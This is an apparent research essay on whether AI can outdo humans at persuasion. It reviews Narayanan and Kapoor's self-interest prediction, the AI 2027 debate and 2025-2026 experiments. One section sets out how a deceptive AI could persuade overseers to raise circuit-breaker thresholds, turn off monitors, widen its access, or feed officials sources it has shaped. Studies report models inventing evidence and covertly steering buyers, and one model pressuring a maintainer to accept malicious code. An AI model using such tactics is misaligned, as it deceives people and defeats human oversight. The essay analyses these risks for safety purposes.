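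Linch defines superhuman persuasion as persuasion clearly better than that of the best humans on several important dimensions. An AI much better than Bill Clinton at politics or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy would be an example. It wouldn't need hypnosis or irresistible arguments. The claim is about future AI, since Linch places today's AI within the human range, nearer the top in short experimental conversations than in real life.

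Most of what Linch counts as persuasion falls outside the self-interest prediction. Linch's definition includes choosing which true facts to mention, changing what people want, and changing what they expect others to do. One of Linch's examples is convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. The general may then join to avoid ending up on the losing side. If enough generals believe the claim, it becomes true. This kind of persuasion could bring down a government without any of the generals being wrong or acting against his own interest.

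Linch also lists harms that fall short of takeover. People might believe false things and handle the arrival of advanced AI worse as a result, or settle on values they would have rejected after more thought. These harms don't require any particular person to make a sacrifice either.

Linch now considers the case for persuasion as an early route to takeover slightly weaker, but still stands by most of the analysis. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 on the pace of AI research at Anthropic. In a note added after that report, Linch wrote that superhuman persuasion, in the sense above, now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. If AI can already do research without people, it may have less need to win them over.

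### What if AI can persuade the overseers?

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control relies on their proposal for many overlapping safeguards as well as their prediction that AI persuasion will hit a limit. Some of these safeguards would work even if AI became extremely persuasive. A circuit breaker automatically stops a system when it crosses a preset threshold. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that code meets its specification. Neither requires anyone to make a good decision under pressure, although an AI might still persuade an engineer to raise the threshold.

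Limits on access are more vulnerable to persuasion. The principle of least privilege gives a system only the access its task requires, but an AI that can't send money may be able to persuade someone in accounts to send it, and an administrator who trusts the AI may give it wider access. Human approval of every action is weaker still. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect it to become a formality or be outcompeted by less safe alternatives, because checking everything removes most of the benefit of automation.

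Institutions can protect themselves by requiring several people to agree. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading any one official, and three had to approve independently, it would succeed 0.1% of the time. But the officials' decisions may not be independent. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI wants her to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. A think-tank report, emails from constituents and a remark by her chief of staff all seem to confirm it, but the AI has shaped all three. If three officials rely on the same AI in this way, its chance of getting all three approvals could be much closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

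The politician has good reason to believe the AI, because she once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill and her state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will make a system prove itself on less important work before they trust it with important decisions. That would catch a clumsy or unreliable system, but a deceptive one could earn trust by building the same good record. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect lies. The scenario is also a worst case, in which the AI is trying hard to deceive and the government has taken no precautions. Using separate AIs to check one another and avoiding a large memory shared across the government would each make the deception harder.

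A more basic problem is that the self-interest prediction offers less reassurance than it seems to, because it doesn't cover actions that endanger everybody but do little harm to the person who takes them. An engineer who turns off a monitor because an AI has convinced him that it keeps raising false alarms usually gives up nothing. Neither does an official who grants a helpful system more access. The tests in the 2024 study, where participants lost nothing by being persuaded, may therefore be closer to the real danger than Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

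Their safeguards may still be useful. Banks, which have long dealt with talented con artists, require two signatures because any one employee might be dishonest or fooled. If AI is no more persuasive than skilled humans, such checks are a sensible starting point, though they would face many more attempts. If AI becomes far better than skilled humans at persuading officials, nobody knows from experience how well the checks would work.

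### The exchanges with the *AI 2027* authors

The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, because it gains time, but expects control to fail later. It compares the problem to spying, where even an agency with excellent computer security has to worry that some of its staff work for the enemy. The group also expects very advanced AI to help companies influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. If so, regulators wouldn't be a fixed barrier that slows AI down, since AI could help change their minds.

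Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, debated Narayanan in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). Bankless framed the central issue as capability versus power, a distinction that *AI as Normal Technology* also starts from. The dispute over control is about whether people can limit the power of capable AI systems, and persuasion is one way such a system could gain more.

The two groups' joint statement in Asterisk doesn't mention persuasion. They agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may not behave as they intend, and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems by itself, and they want independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. But people have to carry out these rules, and some of them will be taking advice from AI. The groups disagree about what happens as AI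 improves. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment will help manage the effects of AI, while the *AI 2027* group expects those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

### Resilience

Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have put more weight on coping with failures than on ruling them out. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced the founding of STABL and called for a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part. They described resilience as "the most neglected component today" and said it must become central. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't assume anyone can keep persuasive systems from people who would misuse them.

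In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor took resilience to mean a system's capacity to deal with harm. Their proposals included support for a free press, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. These would help against persuasion even if the self-interest prediction is wrong. A free press gives an official a source of information that doesn't pass through her AI adviser, as long as journalists don't all rely on the same AI. If the AI fails to convince one of her colleagues, whistleblower protection makes it safer for that colleague to speak up.

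Resilience works best when somebody notices the harm and wants to undo it. A family that loses money to a cloned voice will report it, and the bank can change its rules. Binder's trades would be harder to deal with, because everyone who made one would have a reason to keep it.

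## What persuasion experiments show about their prediction

An experiment that refuted the self-interest prediction would have to compare AI with trained persuaders as both tried to talk people into a real loss. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 did not do this. The best comparison with skilled people put very little at stake, and other experiments compared AI with untrained people, advertisements or no persuader.

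### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

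The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations and earned £140 an hour.

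| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

These three experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained humans are already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, but AI moved opinions about 50% further than elite debaters did. The experiments don't test the prediction itself, because participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy.

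In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

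This result comes closest to contradicting the prediction, because trained humans took part and people gave up money. But the AI's lead was about 15 pence per person. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a £20 bonus in 2025, so they could dismiss this result without changing their standard after the fact. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the study overstates the finding, since gifts of less than a pound may not be a good guide to ordinary donations.

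The effects faded too. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they offered its participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect from either kind of conversation.

### The advantage of speed

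Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The researchers then made the AI write at roughly human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds. Participants largely couldn't tell true claims from false ones, and false claims seemed to work about as well.

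This may partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it suggests that AI has no mysterious power over people. Message for message, it argued about as well as a very good debater. But they say human slowness is also what lets AI far outperform people at chess. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* defends the forecasting half of their prediction by saying that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't give a decisive advantage to whoever computes faster. Arguing by text apparently does, and a campaign or a fraudster has no reason to slow its AI down.

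The experiment also didn't compare AI with people who have AI to help them, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped debaters from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared earlier. A debater with a large file of prepared answers might do better. One who pasted in an AI's answers would probably do better still, but then the AI would be doing most of the persuading.

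### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a single policy may be easier to change than a preference between candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin and colleagues assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland in 2025.

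According to Smithsonian magazine, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris AI moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. These effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements, but the AI wasn't compared with trained people in conversation. Participants also had nothing to lose by changing their rating of a candidate. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign.

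Whether chatbots are more persuasive than campaign ads depends on the model. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reported an experiment with 5,267 people in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which used newer models and 19,145 participants, the chatbots were more persuasive than the videos. If models keep getting more persuasive, a finding that AI only matches a human standard may soon be out of date.

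### When being persuaded costs something

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion on people who had a reason to resist it. Quiz takers earned money for each correct answer on a ten-question quiz. As they worked, a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with them, arguing for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful.

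Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. These figures aren't rates of successful deception, because each question had only two options and some people would have been wrong without any persuasion. The ten-point gap is still informative, and it amounts to about one extra wrong answer for every two quiz takers over five misleading questions.

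Being misled into losing money is against a person's interest in the ordinary sense, as it was for the Canadian couple, so the quiz tests the prediction more directly than any of the policy debates do. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were online participants with a financial incentive and no special training. The result narrows the prediction by showing that AI can beat motivated amateurs at this kind of deception, though it doesn't show whether AI can beat a professional fraudster.

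Claude's influence also declined during the quiz, as people found out that its advice was unreliable, while the human persuaders' influence did not. This is weak evidence against the fear that an AI could persuade people through persistence alone. The result may not apply to lies that people can't quickly check.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested whether a shopping chatbot could steer people toward sponsored books. Participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue and could later swap it for $1. When the chatbot had instructions to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of people picked one, far more than when sponsored books merely appeared among the options. Only 17.9% noticed the steering, and 9.5% did when the chatbot had instructions to hide it. At worst, participants got a book they liked less than another. The experiment shows that AI can steer people without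 most of them noticing, but it included no human salesperson, so it doesn't show that AI does this better than a person.

Studies of how AI changes opinions may not show what it could get people to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Signing took a little of each person's time. But the effects on opinion and on behaviour were unrelated, so an AI that is good at changing minds may not be equally good at getting people to act.

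### Conspiracy theories

A false belief can harm people later even if it does no harm at first. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard version of GPT-4o was nearly as effective at promoting the theories.

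GPT-4o was allowed to lie, and about a quarter of its checkable claims in favour of the theories were false. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. A second conversation that corrected the falsehoods brought this down to 10%. On average, corrections also left people less convinced than they had been at the start.

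Telling the model to use only accurate information cut its effect to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. The remaining effect shows how an AI can mislead people by selecting true facts. Some newer models were more persuasive than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief in them by 14 points. The outcome depended heavily on how the developer had built the model.

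Costello and colleagues' work is relevant to both of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims but settles neither. It shows that AI can convince people of outright falsehoods in conversation, a use that the 2024 count of election deepfakes barely covered. But people who came to believe a theory were not much more willing to post about it, so the falsehood would spread slowly beyond those who had talked to the AI. The work does not test the self-interest prediction, because it included no human persuaders and participants gave up nothing material.

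None of the experiments so far contradicts the prediction outright, but the donation and quiz results narrow it to cases where the stakes are larger or the human persuaders more skilled than in those experiments. The other studies don't test the prediction, because they lack a sacrifice by participants, a trained human persuader to compare with the AI, or both.

### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

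In all of these experiments, participants agreed to spend time on the subject. Kalla's eight-week experiment also tested persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to that. One group of its 3,160 participants used the chatbot that slipped in arguments against their view on an economic policy, a second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had the openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much.

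A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 64% of it, while a shift of 0.034 would move them above only 51%. On a yes-or-no question, these shifts correspond to 21 points and 1 point. If 40 in 100 people supported the policy beforehand, 61 would support it after the open conversation and 41 after eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

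The chatbot easily reached the people in the hidden-persuasion group because they were already using it, but their attention wasn't on economic policy. Somebody who wants help with a cover letter gives an AI few openings to discuss the minimum wage, and a passing remark contains far fewer claims than a conversation devoted to the subject. Based on Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the number of claims, one would expect a weak effect.

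Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for a chatbot that waits for an opening, but a small effect can matter if the audience is large enough. If a popular chatbot shifted opinion by one percentage point among ten million voters, 100,000 people would change sides on the policy. The contrast might also shrink over time, because the effects of a single conversation fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the original effect remained after a month. Kalla's experiment doesn't test the self-interest prediction, since participants risked nothing and no human persuader took part.

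Simon also regards attention as the main obstacle. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI can produce arguments for almost nothing, but on these figures it would reduce the cost per persuaded voter by only about a quarter to a half.

Linch gives the real-world record more weight than the laboratory results, and places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding a crowd's attention, which a 14-minute chat can't measure. Linch acknowledges that this is a rough judgement.

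However, AI was persuasive in one case outside the laboratory. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in four months, often under invented identities. Linch reports that they ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. This result fits the explanation based on attention, because the forum's users had asked to hear counterarguments. It also shows how persuasive AI can be when it is allowed to lie about its identity, which most experiments don't permit.

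### What 100,000 campaign texts might achieve

A rough calculation shows how much attention matters. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply, the rate Tadepalli gives for one campaign. If 10–20% of those 1,700 people stay engaged, 170–340 remain. If opinion among them shifts by 21 points, as it did after Kalla's open conversation, 36–71 people change their minds.

The reply rate is realistic, and perhaps too high. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that a group backing a judicial candidate texted over 1.1 million undecided voters and received just over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%. At that rate, the result would be 19–38 people. At 10%, the top of the range one vendor claims, it would be 210–420.

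The share of people who stay engaged is less certain, because the sources differ on whether that means an hour of conversation or ten texts. The requirement may also be too strict, since a 14-minute chat was enough to persuade people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If all 1,700 people who replied stayed that long, about 357 would change their minds.

The 21-point shift is the most doubtful assumption. It concerns an economic policy and comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study. Candidate preferences in the US moved by less than four points. If the texts changed four votes in every hundred conversations, the campaign would gain 7–14 votes, provided the effect lasted until election day. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would help less than getting more people to answer it.

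### Harms linked to chatbots

Some critics argue that the prediction is already proving false. Their evidence includes a 2025 study in Nature Human Behaviour, in which GPT-4 usually out-argued human opponents when it had personal information about the person it was debating. The study meets neither of the prediction's conditions, because the opponents were ordinary online participants and nobody had to sacrifice anything. Hackenburg and colleagues' work has also largely superseded it.

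The critics also point to suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots, including those of a fourteen-year-old and a Belgian man. If a chatbot persuaded someone to end their life, the harm would be far greater than anything an experiment could test. Transcripts can show whether a chatbot encouraged the person or failed to direct them to help, but they can't establish on their own what would have happened without the chatbot, because people already in distress may be more likely to confide in one.

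Researchers can't tell whether chatbots contribute to suicides just by counting the suicides among users. If 100 million people used chatbots and ten in every 100,000 people died by suicide each year, 10,000 users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. Researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or check whether suicides fell after a company changed its product. Individual cases still matter for deciding what a company should have done, and a chatbot can contribute to a death without being its only cause.

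A companion chatbot that agrees with everything a desperate person writes may do great harm without pursuing any goal. This still counts as persuasion under the broad definition, since the conversation changed what someone did, but it is weak evidence of whether AI is more skilled than a trained human who deliberately tries to talk somebody into harm. Intent is easier to see in a July 2026 cybersecurity test, described in AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), in which a model tried to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code.

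In a September 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that election manipulation had not materialised and that harms from companion chatbots had surprised most observers. They mentioned "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that seem to develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot, and blamed it partly on chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. They also restated their prediction about persuasion, nine months before Hackenburg and colleagues published their results in 2026.

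The limit on campaign texts also doesn't apply to companion chatbots, whose users seek them out, return often and may trust them more than a stranger. A single conversation with a paid participant is little evidence of what months of such use could do, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future study.
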